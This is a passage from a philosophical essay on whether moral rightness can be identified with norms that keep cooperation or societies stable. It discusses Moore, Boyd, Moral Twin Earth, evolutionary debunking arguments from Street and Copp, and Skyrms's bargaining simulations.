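Comparing whole societies is difficult even without these complications. Because neighbours borrow from one another, ten similar societies may amount to only one or two independent pieces of evidence. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a society's end. The Roman state lasted nearly a thousand years longer if it ended with the fall of Constantinople in 1453 than if it ended in the west in 476. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists further problems with databases built from anthropologists' reports: information is missing in systematic ways, the groups don't represent humanity as a whole, and some coding schemes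 are out of date.

### From lasting rules to right ones

Better data would reduce these problems, but even a complete record of what every society has praised and how long every rule has lasted would not by itself show that lasting rules are right. The stability view itself holds that a whole society can be mistaken, so a society's praise for a rule does not prove the rule right. Punishment can also sustain almost any custom, including burning one's own grain, so a rule can last without being right.

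A defender of the theory could test it by choosing a measure of how good a rule is, such as how well the worst-off people fare under it, and checking whether rules that last score better. The measure would have to come from somewhere other than the data on survival. Defining "right" as "lasting" or "good for cooperation" would settle the question in advance.

The figures on shared resources come closest to such a test. Communities did much better when most users could help change the rules and when benefits matched contributions, and many people would call both conditions fair on other grounds. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, irrigation communities normally base each member's share of the water and required contribution on how much land the member owns. In a drought, they change the rule so that every member has enough to survive. These findings offer some encouragement to people who hope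 that fairness and durability go together, but the fairness extends only to members, and six of the 26 successful communities with clear records did not give most users a say in the rules.

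## How could the word "right" refer to a fact about institutions?

Even if social scientists knew exactly which norms keep cooperation going, a defender of the stability view would still have to explain why "right" refers to those norms. G. E. Moore thought no such explanation could succeed, and one of the people he argued against held a theory much like this one.

### Moore against Spencer

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that people call conduct good when it is more evolved and bad when it is less evolved. He thought conduct evolves toward whatever lets people live full lives, raise their children and help others do the same, and that it can finish evolving only in permanently peaceful societies. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that being more evolved is not the same as being better. If the earth cooled, he pointed out,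 the creatures fittest to survive might be ones we consider far inferior to ourselves.

Moore admitted that Spencer's view was hard to determine. Spencer also wrote that life is worth preserving only if it brings more pleasure than pain, which would make pleasure the standard and evolution at most a sign of it. Theories about stability can likewise treat it as a sign of rightness or as the standard. Railton treats unrest as a symptom of injustice, whereas stronger versions of the stability view hold that rightness consists in stability.

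Moore's attack on Spencer relies on a general argument. If "bachelor" means "unmarried man", nobody who understands both expressions can wonder whether bachelors are unmarried. So if "good" meant "more evolved", nobody who understood the words could wonder whether more evolved conduct is good. But people do wonder about that, and Moore thought they could raise the same question about any natural property. He concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

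Knowing that a rule keeps a society stable also leaves open whether the rule is right. Someone can accept that leaving all the land to eldest sons has kept a country peaceful for three hundred years, and would for three hundred more, and still wonder whether the rule is right. Her doubt may be mistaken, but it doesn't mean she has misunderstood the word "right".

Many naturalists accept that "right" and a description of a fact about institutions differ in meaning, but deny that this matters. In 1750, people who knew what "water" meant could doubt that water was a compound. Most educated people thought it was an element. The question was open, but water was still H₂O. Two expressions can refer to one thing without having the same meaning, so an open question doesn't show that there are two things.

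This reply protects Spencer's theory as well as it protects the stability view, so it gives no reason to believe either. With water, we also know how the word came to refer to H₂O. People used it for the stuff in rivers and wells, and that stuff was H₂O. Rightness isn't a substance that people can sample and name, so a defender of the stability view needs another account of how "right" gets its reference. Philosophers have offered two. One relies on the causes that shape how people use moral words, and the other on what moral judgements evolved to do.

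### Boyd's cluster of goods

Richard Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, borrows a theory of reference from the philosophy of science. (He is not the Robert Boyd who modelled punishment.) On his theory, a word refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include rough methods for recognising clear cases, the passing down of roughly true beliefs, and deference to people who know more. Boyd says the kind then *regulates* the use of the word.

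Regulation is compatible with serious mistakes about the thing a word refers to. Newton's followers referred to mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time, and biologists before Darwin referred to species even though nearly all of them thought God had designed each one. In the same way, people could refer to moral goodness for thousands of years while believing that it depends on God's will.

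Boyd's own account of goodness starts from human needs. Some are physical, and others probably include love and friendship, joint projects, control over one's own life, art, and recreation. He thinks the things that satisfy these needs tend to occur together, partly because each, in moderation, makes the others easier to get. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy, rough equality, courtesy and access to education also help hold them together. For Boyd, moral goodness is this cluster of goods plus whatever keeps it together, and an action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens the arrangements. He compares balancing these goods to designing a car, where economy, comfort and performance can conflict, but a good engineer balances them and finds ways to get more of each.

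Health is a cluster of the same kind. No exact list of features makes a person healthy, and some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill. Boyd therefore expects some moral questions to have no true answer, just as there may be no fact about exactly when one species became two. This would suit a defender of the stability view who thinks two inheritance rules can be equally good.

This theory makes institutions part of what goodness is, but it requires the cluster of goods to be stable, not the society. A dictatorship that lasted five centuries by keeping its subjects frightened and ignorant would rate poorly by this standard. Boyd says little about the word "right" because he treats obligation and justice as derived from goodness and leaves the derivation for another time.

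The theory depends on the empirical assumption that human goods support one another. Boyd calls this assumption optimistic, and one of his examples suggests how it could be false. He says people could explore their need for art only in cultures where at least some classes had leisure. If those classes had leisure because others did their work, the goods supported one another for those classes at the expense of everyone else.

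Boyd considers a related objection, that the interests of kings and aristocrats, rather than human well-being, seem to have regulated sixteenth-century talk about the divine right of kings. He agrees that the doctrine came from those interests, but replies that it could serve the king only because talk of rights was often enough connected with what ordinary people needed. Similarly, he argues, racist theories of intelligence can make inequality look justified only because "intelligence" refers in other contexts to a trait that people recognise.

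That seems correct, but it shows only that human needs are one influence on moral language. Rulers' interests, group loyalty and ideas about purity influence it too. Boyd has to show that, over time, the influence of human needs brings moral beliefs closer to the truth despite the other influences. His best evidence is that we identify the moral words in a foreign language by looking for discussions of human goods and harms.

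### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. The inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. If a visitor from Earth says "that isn't water" and a local says "yes, it is", both are right, and they are not really disagreeing.

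Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth* and several related papers, used a version of this story to argue against Boyd. In their version, the inhabitants of the other planet use "good" much as we do. They use it to think about people's well-being and to decide how to act, and they usually let judgments about what is good override other considerations. But on Earth the word is regulated by whether an action produces the most happiness, and on the other planet by whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle. By Boyd's theory, the two words therefore refer to different properties, so an Earthling who calls an action "good" and a twin who calls it "not good" could both be speaking the truth. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result, because the two disagree about the action.

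To test the stability view, we need two societies whose moral words follow different stabilising norms. Suppose that on Earth the word "right" follows the norms that produce the greatest total gains while still giving everyone a reason to cooperate. On Twin Earth, it follows the norms that leave the worst-off cooperators with the most. Both sets of norms keep societies going. People on both planets consider the two packages for five people described earlier, an unequal one with a larger total and an equal one that is slightly better for the worst-off. An Earthling says that the unequal package is right, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't. If each word refers to the norms that regulate it, both statements are true. But if the two speakers had to share a society, they would still disagree about which package to adopt.

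A defender might answer that both words refer to one general property, such as belonging to a near-optimal package. This answer works when societies differ only in their circumstances, as Britain and France do with driving. But here the circumstances are the same on both planets, and the speakers disagree about what counts as "near-optimal".

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Boyd by pointing to a condition that critics tend to overlook. For a word to refer to goodness, its users must have enough access to goodness for their beliefs about it to improve with further thought. If people on the two planets would come to use the word the same way after further unbiased reasoning, they were probably talking about the same property, and their disagreement was real. If their uses would never converge, at most one group was getting closer to the truth about goodness, so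 the groups must differ in how they use the word, in how accurate their first beliefs were, or in how reliable their methods are. Väyrynen argues that once we imagine any of those differences, it is no longer clear that the two groups are talking about the same thing.

The first half of this reply is convincing and fits disagreements like the one over slavery, where many people did change their minds. The second half works less well for the five-person packages. Both planets could know everything about the effects of each package, and we can't accuse either of a bad method without first deciding how much equality matters. They might never converge, yet this looks like as clear a moral disagreement as there could be. Väyrynen mentions Boyd's later suggestion that if moral views developed toward incomparable ways for people to flourish, "good" might refer partly to each. A defender could accept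 that, but it comes close to David Wong's pluralism and means that neither planet is mistaken about the packages.

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow question the assumption that people have to mean the same thing to disagree. They think that whether a disagreement is genuine depends on the speakers' attitudes, not on what their words refer to. If foreigners applied "right" only to vigorous exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness. We think of Horgan and Timmons's twins as disagreeing with us partly because the word plays the same role in their lives as in ours. The Earthling and the twin with their two packages have conflicting attitudes, since each wants a society that rules out the other's.

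This answers the objection as Horgan and Timmons state it, but the stability view needs more. A non-cognitivist like Ayer can also describe the quarrel as a clash of attitudes. A defender of the stability view wanted the facts about institutions to show who was right, but they can't do that here because each speaker has the facts right.

Other philosophers change the account of what fixes reference. *Good on Twin Earth* notes that people defer to chemists about what water is, but not to scientists about what is good. They revise their use of "good" when their moral theory changes. The paper suggests that the kinds that regulate moral beliefs are those that matter normatively, rather than those that figure in causal explanations. David Brink similarly ties reference to speakers' intention to pick out whatever can justify people's conduct and institutions to others, a proposal discussed in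 *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022).

On either account, the inhabitants of the two planets can be talking about the same property and disagreeing about it. But then social science alone can no longer settle what "right" refers to. To find out whether the relevant fact is total gains or the position of the worst-off, the inhabitants have to argue about which matters morally. Someone who knew all the sociology could still find that question open, as Moore would have predicted.

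### What an alarm call means

William Harms tried to connect moral words with facts through evolution. In "Adaptation and Moral Realism" (2000), he argued that if morality is an adaptation, moral judgements have objective truth conditions. His 1999 draft, *The Evolution of Normative Systems*, explains how this would work using *teleosemantics*, the theory that what a signal means depends on what it evolved to do. He takes most of this theory from the philosopher Ruth Millikan.

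Vervet monkeys in Kenya have three alarm calls. They respond to the eagle call by looking up, to the python call by standing and searching the ground, and to the leopard call by running up a tree. Harms holds that the leopard call is true in the situations where running up a tree has helped in the way that explains why the signalling system evolved, namely when a leopard is dangerously close.

A call's truth condition is different from what triggers it. A monkey may call because it hears grass rustling, and if an antelope made the noise, the call is false. *Teleosemantics* (2016) makes the same point, arguing that the truth condition depends on how the monkeys that hear the call behave and when that behaviour would be appropriate.

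A monkey's alarm call can be about leopards even if it is false most of the time. Suppose climbing a tree uses 1 unit of a monkey's energy, and staying on the ground near a leopard does harm equivalent to losing 50 units on average. Then climbing is the better choice whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 50. Nine calls out of ten could be false alarms, and natural selection would still favour responding to them. The call would still be about leopards because the true alarms explain why the monkeys have it.

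### From leopards to "that is wrong"

Harms thinks some signals evolved to correct other behaviour. He uses the biologist Robert Trivers's 1971 theory that once our ancestors had generous feelings toward one another, cheats could exploit them, and anger at cheats evolved as a protection. If so, anger is a signal that something has gone wrong with cooperation.

Suppose people evolved to follow the rule that when someone who has fed you is hungry, you share your food with him. Harms represents a rule like this as a pair, a condition C and a response R. The rule fails when C occurs and R does not, as when a man turns away a hungry friend who fed him last week. If anger evolved to correct failures of this kind, then anger at the man is accurate, and "That is wrong", used to express that anger, is true. Harms thinks that philosophers like Ayer were right to say that moral remarks express feelings,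 but too quick to conclude that the remarks can't be true.

Rules of this kind have two features that moral rules seem to have. People can break them, unlike laws of nature, and no community can change them by decree, because they depend on what happened in the past. But a species with a different evolutionary history would have different rules, and Harms accepts this.

Harms brings in institutions through the example of driving on the wrong side of the road, which is foolish, endangers others, and breaks a convention. He suggests that people may have a separate evolved system for correcting each kind of failure, in which case the act is wrong in three senses. There might also be a system for judging how well conventions serve their purpose.

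In the village where every household must burn part of its grain, a household that keeps its grain breaks a convention. If people evolved to get angry at convention-breakers, "that is wrong" is true of the household. If they also evolved to condemn useless conventions, "this custom is wrong" is true as well. The stability view needs the second judgement rather than the first. Harms says only that people might have a system that produces it, and he adds that "wrong" may have as many meanings as there are systems that use it.

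Harms also explains why Moore's question seems open. When we see someone mistreat a child, we feel revulsion and say "they shouldn't do that!" A biologist with complete knowledge of our evolution could describe exactly when that reaction is accurate, but the description wouldn't move us as the revulsion does. Harms thinks the two have the same truth condition, but the revulsion evolved to make people stop, whereas the description only informs them. This is a good answer to the charge that the biologist's description leaves something out, but it doesn't show that the revulsion has the truth condition Harms gives it.

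### Joyce's reply

Harms's conclusion depends on the assumption that natural selection produced moral judgement. Pölzler (2017), in *Are moral judgements adaptations?*, gives three reasons why it is so difficult to tell whether it did. Richard Joyce makes clear in his reply, *Moral realism and teleosemantics* (2001), that Harms argues only for a conditional claim, not for moral realism outright.

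But even someone who grants the "if" can resist the conclusion, because teleosemantics applies directly only to fairly simple signals. Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, illustrates this with unicorns, crediting the underlying idea to Joyce and others. No unicorn ever helped our ancestors, so the concept of a unicorn can't get its meaning the way the leopard call does. It gets its meaning from simpler concepts, such as having four legs and having a horn. Each of these applies to real things, but nothing real fits the whole description.

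An error theorist can say the same about moral wrongness. The concept may combine damage to cooperation, which many acts cause, with a demand that binds everyone regardless of what they want. If no such demands exist, "that is wrong" is false, even if believing it was useful to our ancestors.

Even if Joyce is right, Harms may still be right that anger at cheats accurately signals that someone has broken a rule of cooperation, much as hunger accurately signals an empty stomach. But Harms can no longer infer from the accuracy of the feeling that the moral statement is true. To recover that inference, he would have to show that "wrong" just expresses the feeling, or that the idea of a binding demand isn't essential to the concept of wrongness.

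Defenders of the stability view have another reason to be careful with Harms's theory, because it makes moral truth depend on the past. Suppose our ancestors evolved to get angry at anyone who traded with an enemy band, and this anger served to keep raiding parties together. Then "it is wrong to trade with them" could be true today, even if trade would now make everyone better off. Sterelny and Fraser avoid this problem because they judge norms by how well those norms serve people's interests now.

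The relevant history would be more recent if it involved cultural selection instead of natural selection. *From Is to Ought* proposes explaining moral norms by extending the idea of function from biology to culture, though it denies that moral principles follow from biological ones. But in the grain-burning village, the practice of condemning people who keep their grain has survived because it enforces the burning, so enforcing the burning may be its function.

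### A function nearer to the stability view

Later work gives moral judgement a function that fits the stability view better. Sinclair proposes that moral judgements evolved to help people coordinate for mutual benefit. Animals that groom one another all gain from removing parasites, but some do best with ten minutes of grooming a day and others with two hours. Humans constantly face new problems of this kind, and talking about right and wrong lets them settle on a pattern without fighting.

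The philosopher Allan Gibbard told a similar story and concluded that moral judgements don't need to correspond to any facts, because their function is to coordinate people's attitudes. Sinclair answers with a story about a group that agrees to condemn whatever sexual practices Anna condemns, and Anna condemns all of them. The group coordinates perfectly, but its members are frustrated and its population plummets. Moral judgements therefore fulfil their function only if they depend on which patterns of behaviour benefit people.

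Sinclair therefore thinks that the judgement that an act is wrong means both that the act belongs to a mutually disadvantageous pattern of behaviour and, roughly, "Stop it!" Millikan had similarly described a hen's food call as both informing the chicks that there is food and telling them to come.

The first message is very close to what the stability view requires, but Sinclair doesn't think it makes moral realism true. He applies Moore's test and finds that someone could accept that murder belongs to a mutually disadvantageous pattern without accepting that it is wrong. The comparison with water doesn't help, he says, because he is asking what the judgement means, not which property wrongness is. He also doubts that any combination of plain descriptions could have the force of a recommendation. He thinks people who believe that moral judgements describe moral facts therefore face problems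 that expressivists don't.

A defender of the stability view can accept most of this, since the view is about which property wrongness is. If moral judgements evolved to respond to harmful patterns of behaviour, that is some reason to think that wrongness is related to those patterns. It isn't enough reason to identify wrongness with them, because error theorists and expressivists can also accept that moral judgements respond to these patterns.

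How we describe the patterns also matters. If wrong acts are those that belong to a pattern that is disadvantageous to everyone involved, slavery doesn't qualify, because the owners gain. Sinclair sometimes describes wrong acts instead as those that are not part of a mutually beneficial pattern, which would seem to cover slavery, since the slaves lose. But he measures benefit against a baseline of no cooperation, so slavery would count as mutually beneficial if the slaves would starve without their owners' food.

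## Did moral beliefs evolve to be true or only to be useful?

Harms and Sinclair treat the usefulness of moral judgements to our ancestors as a clue to what those judgements are about, but Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, sees it as a problem for moral realists. She argues that if natural selection gave us our values because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, it would be a strange coincidence if those values also matched moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

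### Street's dilemma

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay help with help. They could have held the opposite values, but creatures that saw reason to seek danger and attack their kin would soon die or kill their young, and their values would disappear with them. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some inclination to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

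Street thinks selection worked on older, wordless tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies shaped the judgements we now put into words. She doesn't think we inherit full judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you", since people who disagree about them mostly differ in culture, not in genes. If we had evolved different tendencies, we would have had different morals. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals, and the lionesses mate with the killers soon afterwards. If humans had evolved like lions, men might have felt that circumstances demanded such killings, and women might not have held the killings against them.

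Street admits that this is speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on the evolutionary story being roughly right. Pölzler's doubts about whether moral judgement is itself an adaptation weaken her argument less than they weaken Harms's, because hers requires only that the older tendencies be adaptations.

Realists, in her strict sense, think that some evaluative truths don't depend on our attitudes, even the ones we would have after reflection. They therefore have to say how natural selection's influence on our values relates to these truths.

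If natural selection has no relation to moral truth, then it has pushed our values around as wind and tide push a boat whose crew wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might land there, but only by luck, so most of our moral beliefs are probably false. One reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting, just as a crew can steer. Street answers that we can test moral judgements only against other moral judgements, which doesn't help if most of the ones we started with are false. McKay (2023) defends her on this point in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, arguing that moral reflection is not autonomous.

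We also can't just throw out the judgements that selection favoured and keep the rest. Horn points out in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that a judgement may come from selection even if it does nothing for our reproductive success today. A taste for sugar and fat, for example, kept our hungry ancestors alive but now contributes to heart disease.

The realist can instead say that selection led us toward the truth. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection might have given us the ability to respond to reasons, as it gave cheetahs their speed and giraffes their long necks. She calls this the *tracking account*, on which certain moral beliefs helped our ancestors because the beliefs were true. Her alternative, the *adaptive link account*, is that the beliefs helped because they connected a circumstance with a useful response. The thought "she helped me, so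 I should help her" connects being helped with helping in return, much as a hand pulls back from a hot surface or a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect.

The two accounts differ in which facts we have to mention. We have to mention predators to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that one was near, since false beliefs about predators wasted energy or got people eaten. But to explain why it helped to believe that parents should care for their children, we need only say that parents who believed this cared for their children, and more of those children survived. Horn adds that this belief would have been just as useful even if we were in fact morally obliged to kill our children.

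Street therefore thinks the adaptive link account is the better scientific explanation. It needs no moral truths on top of the other facts, and it also explains beliefs that the tracking account handles badly, such as the common belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment. A tendency to favour relatives and people likely to return favours would explain this belief, but few realists would want to explain it by saying that outsiders really do deserve worse.

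### Where usefulness and truth meet

The stability view seems well placed to answer Street. If moral truths are facts about what keeps cooperation going, then "Help those who have helped you" is a correct norm because people who return help can go on cooperating. The tendency to return help spread for much the same reason, so a biologist who explains it by the gains from reciprocity is already citing the moral fact, even without calling it moral.

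Horn's surprise also becomes impossible, at least for creatures like us. A group whose members killed their children would have nobody left to cooperate. Killing them could become a duty only if human life changed so much that caring for children no longer helped sustain a society. In that case, a tendency to care for them would probably be less useful too.

But selection favors what helps reproduction, which isn't always what helps cooperation. A male lion gains by killing a rival's cubs, though the pride loses its young. A bias against outsiders may have helped one human band take another's land. Selection also acted mostly on people in small bands, whereas the facts that matter to us now are about societies of millions. Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, so they can accept a loose match between evolved beliefs and moral facts. David Copp asked how loose the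 match can be before Street's first option applies again.

### Copp and the code a society needs

According to Copp, the point of morality is to let people who live together get along, cope with shared difficulties, and cooperate to meet their needs. His *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* responds to David Braybrooke, who had found much the same idea in Aquinas, Hobbes, Locke, Hume and Rousseau.

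Copp distinguishes moral standards from moral propositions. "Do not torture anyone!" is a standard, and since it is an imperative, it is neither true nor false. "Torture is wrong" is a proposition, and it is true if the matching standard has the right kind of status. Similarly, in etiquette, "It is impolite to wear hats indoors" might be true because the local conventions include a rule against it and following those conventions makes social life more pleasant.

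In 1995, Copp based moral truth on the code that a society would be rational to choose. This made moral truth depend on a standard of rational choice, which seems to need a justification of its own, and so on. He now prefers a version without the choice, in which a moral standard has the right standing if it belongs to the code whose acceptance would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values. A society can meet its own needs only if it enables its members to meet theirs.

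Copp leaves out the society's existing *moral* values because they may be mistaken. For example, a code that permits birth control might serve a society best even though nearly all its members are certain that birth control is wrong. On his theory, those members are mistaken, but wrongness is still always relative to a society, much as an object's weight is relative to a gravitational field.

Copp used this theory to answer Street in 2008. People whose groups shared food and settled quarrels presumably raised more children than people whose groups fell apart. Selection would then have favoured a tendency to approve of roughly what a society's best code requires. Copp needs the resulting beliefs only to have come close enough to the truth for reasoning to correct the remaining errors, not to have spread because they were true. He calls this "quasi-tracking".

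Street published a reply in the same year. *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument* recounts part of it, the objection that Copp relies on his own moral intuitions. His explanation shows that our beliefs are roughly true if his theory is, but the reasons for accepting the theory come from the same set of evolved judgements. The objection has force. A rival who defined right conduct as whatever multiplies one's descendants could explain even more neatly why our evolved beliefs are roughly true, but nobody would count that as evidence for his definition.

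In the other part of her reply, Street concludes that Copp's view is "not normative realist in the sense targeted by the Darwinian ...", as quoted by the forum commenter Angra Mainyu. Her argument targets the belief in independent facts about what people have reason to do, whereas Copp's theory concerns which code would serve a society, and he treats whether it is rational to be moral as a separate question. Street's title refers to "the varieties of realism worth worrying about", which implies that his is not among them.

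Philosophers still argue about both parts. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) discusses a recent answer to Street on behalf of naturalists and objects that even knowing many facts about what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do.

### Which natural fact is the moral one?

Street anticipated the naturalist's answer in 2006. She grants that selection could equip us to detect natural facts, including those that a naturalist identifies with moral facts, but she asks how we know *which* natural facts those are. Naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink reply that we find out by doing moral theory, which means starting from the judgements we are surest of, such as that Hitler was depraved, and trying to fit them together with one another and with science.

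Selection also shaped the judgements we use to decide which natural fact is the moral one, so the same dilemma applies to them. If selection's influence had nothing to do with which fact that is, we may have picked the wrong one. If selection led us to the right one, our ancestors must have gained something by being right that wrongness is, say, what damages cooperation rather than what weakens the family line. People gain from cooperating, but it is hard to see what they would have gained from being right about what wrongness is.

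This requirement seems too strong. Our ancestors gained from being able to find water, not from knowing that it is H₂O, and the same ability later let chemists collect samples and analyse them. Street herself allows that astrophysics grew out of more basic abilities to learn about our surroundings. A defender of the stability view could say that moral theory likewise grew out of an ability to notice what helps or harms cooperation.

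Our evolved moral judgements respond to reciprocity, but also to kinship and group membership. A defender needs a reason to treat reciprocity as part of morality and the bias against outsiders as a mistake. Saying that the bias damages cooperation assumes that cooperation is the test, and the claim may be false for a band that lives by raiding. Copp's theory illustrates the difficulty, because the code that best meets one society's needs might treat other societies badly. Whether someone rejects the theory for that reason or accepts the result, they are relying on a moral judgement.

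Morton (2019) argues that naturalists, unlike many other realists, can use moral claims to answer the debunking argument without begging the question. Even if Morton is right, being allowed to use a premise doesn't show that it is true. The rival who cares only about descendants is also a naturalist, so he is allowed to do the same.

### What an alien could work out

Some naturalists avoid the dilemma. Street exempts anyone who thinks that our attitudes determine which natural facts are the evaluative ones, and she puts Railton's account of a person's good in this group. If the traveller Lonnie's attitudes changed enough, his fully informed self would want different things for him, and his good would change too. There is therefore no coincidence between his attitudes and his good that needs explaining. Street classifies such theories as antirealist and is sympathetic to one herself, on which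 a person's reasons depend on which of that person's values would survive scrutiny in light of the others.

One could object that Street's antirealism must also rest on evolved judgements. She replies that her theory doesn't depend on human values, because an alien with completely different values but the same standards of evidence could arrive at it by the same reasoning.

The stability view can try to pass this test. An alien anthropologist could record what people praise and punish, and investigate why those habits spread. If it found that they spread mainly because they supported cooperation, it could conclude, without sharing any human values, that human moral words refer to facts about cooperation. Isserow describes a similar method, which identifies moral facts by the role morality plays.

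A defender who argues this way escapes the charge of relying on suspect moral judgements, but the alien has only discovered what *human* moral words refer to. If its own moral words refer to something else, the alien and the humans would be talking past each other, as on Moral Twin Earth, and neither would be mistaken. The defender can still claim that a whole society may be wrong about right and wrong, but she has to give up the claim that creatures with different values are missing something. That loss may be acceptable for a theory about human societies.

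The escape also depends on what the alien finds. If human moral judgements serve kinship and group loyalty as much as cooperation, the alien might report that "right" doesn't refer to any one thing.

### Assuming that survival is good

David Enoch defends a kind of realism that is further from the stability view. He thinks moral facts cause nothing, so he can't say that our ancestors benefited from detecting them. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, he explains the match between moral beliefs and moral facts by a third fact that is connected to both, so neither has to produce the other. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of these beliefs, such as the belief that we should look after our children, will also be true.

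Someone who prefers cooperation to survival could substitute it in the argument. Copp's reply to Street is similar, but his theory connects the usefulness of moral beliefs more closely to their truth. Enoch assumes that survival *is* good without saying that goodness consists in survival, so it is still luck that selection pushed toward something good. If Copp is right about what makes moral statements true, there is much less luck to explain, because part of what made moral beliefs useful also makes them true.

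Horn's objection applies to both. Any argument that evolved beliefs match independent moral truths needs moral premises, and he thinks that once we learn how selection shaped our moral beliefs, we are no longer justified in relying on such premises. Creatures that evolved to value survival would believe that survival is good whether or not it is. Street's lion-like men could use Enoch's argument too, by assuming that it is good for a man to clear the way for his own offspring, observing that selection favoured beliefs that promote this, and concluding that their beliefs are mostly true. Since any species could use the argument to defend almost any values, it is poor evidence that ours are correct.

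Enoch's side can answer that we can't check our eyesight without looking at things, and nobody rejects eyesight for that reason. The sceptic needs moral premises too. Horn concedes that to show that selection's influence had no connection with moral truth, we would need a list of moral truths to compare with our beliefs.

Still, mistakes about the physical world tend to harm us in a way that moral mistakes, on Enoch's view, do not. Someone who overlooks a leopard may be eaten, but nothing comparable happens to someone who wrongly believes that survival is good. The stability view does better than Enoch's, but only up to a point. A village that wrongly thinks it needs to burn its grain to stay united will have less to eat, and its people may notice. But if they are wrong that morality is about staying united and having enough to eat, they could not discover that from a bad harvest.

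## What if a stable or successful society is unjust?

We can also judge a theory of right and wrong by what it implies about particular cases. Most people are surer that genocide is wrong than of any theory about why it is wrong, so they have strong reason to doubt a theory that permits it. This objection applies most strongly to versions of the stability view that tie morality to a group's survival and reproduction.

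### Can genocide help a group survive?

Faria and Campos equate true moral rules with those that help a group survive and reproduce. They count a group as successful only if it survives and outgrows its rivals. They also accept some unwelcome results, such as that universal egalitarianism "cannot be true" if favouring one's own group is adaptive and treating all groups equally is not.

An obvious objection is that rape and genocide could be adaptive too. Faria and Campos reply that both usually aren't. They describe rape within a group as a form of cheating that may benefit the rapist but harms the group, and add that only about 2% of rapes result in insemination. Mass rape by conquerors, they argue, might create a new population hostile to the conquerors, or bring in people whose customs weaken the customs that helped them win the war. The conquerors would do better to raise their own birth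 rate. Faria and Campos also argue that groups often gain more from depending on one another than from genocide.

Even if all this is true, it is the wrong kind of reason to condemn rape. Nobody thinks rape would be less wrong if it led to more pregnancies, and the explanation leaves out what happens to the victim. The argument even suggests that, if the danger of mass rape comes from the survivors and their children, the conquerors could avoid it by killing everyone.

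Faria and Campos concede the "uncomfortable possibility" that acts we find unacceptable may be adaptive in some circumstances. They ask anyone who claims this about a particular case to show that nothing else would have served the group better. Sometimes that might not be hard to show. A small people might have fertile land but no allies, nothing to trade and no way to fight back. A stronger neighbour that killed them all would gain the land and lose almost nothing.

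Collier and Stingl (2013), in *Evolutionary Moral Realism*, avoid this result by denying that morality is "a special kind of fitness", though they think it contributes to fitness. They regard fairness and empathetic caring as real goods in the environments of intelligent social animals, which these animals can come to recognise and respond to. Faria and Campos take this to mean that a true moral rule must be adaptive, but that this isn't enough to make it true. Killing the small people would then be wrong because it is neither fair nor caring, however much land it yields.

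That is the right verdict, but it leaves open what makes fairness good, if not its contribution to fitness. Treating adaptiveness as only a necessary condition for moral truth also gives odd results. Suppose a people refuse on principle to massacre a dangerous neighbour, and the neighbour later wipes them out. Under this condition, their principle would be false because it was maladaptive.

Such cases are less of a problem for Sterelny and Fraser, because they measure success by people's interests rather than by number of descendants. But cooperation can go smoothly even in a society where some members get much less than others.

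### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms begins with two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has a special claim. Each names the share they want, and if the two demands add up to more than the whole cake, both get nothing. Nearly everyone would ask for half, but game theory alone doesn't explain why. If Jack demands 90% and Jill demands 10%, neither can do better by changing only their own demand, so that division is an equilibrium too.

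Skyrms looks for the explanation in how customs spread. He imagines a large population whose members meet at random, divide a cake and tend to copy whoever does well. In the version he analyses in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, people can demand a third, a half or two-thirds. The population can settle into everyone demanding half, or into half the people demanding a third and the rest demanding two-thirds. In the mixed population, people who demand two-thirds get nothing when they meet each other, so they average a third of a cake, the same as people who demand a third. Someone who demanded half would succeed only with people who demand a third and would average a quarter, so the mixture persists even though it wastes a third of the cake on average.

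In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated the division of ten dimes from 100,000 random starting populations to find out how often people end up dividing them equally. In 62,209 of the populations, everyone ended up demanding five. Another 27,469 ended with some people demanding four and others six, and the rest ended in more unequal mixtures. With larger or smaller coins, between 57% and 63% of starting populations reached equal division.

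Equal division is much more likely to take over if people deal with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with the eight nearest players and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, on average after about sixteen generations. A player inside a cluster of fair players gets five dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in all. A player just outside the cluster who demands six gets nothing from the three fair players he faces, and at most 30 from the other five. Players around the edge therefore copy the fair players, and the cluster grows.

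Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* compares agents who care only about their own share in a bargain with agents who also dislike inequality, and dislike it more the wider the gap between the two shares. When pairs bargain repeatedly and learn as they go, the agents who dislike inequality get more on average and eventually take over the population.

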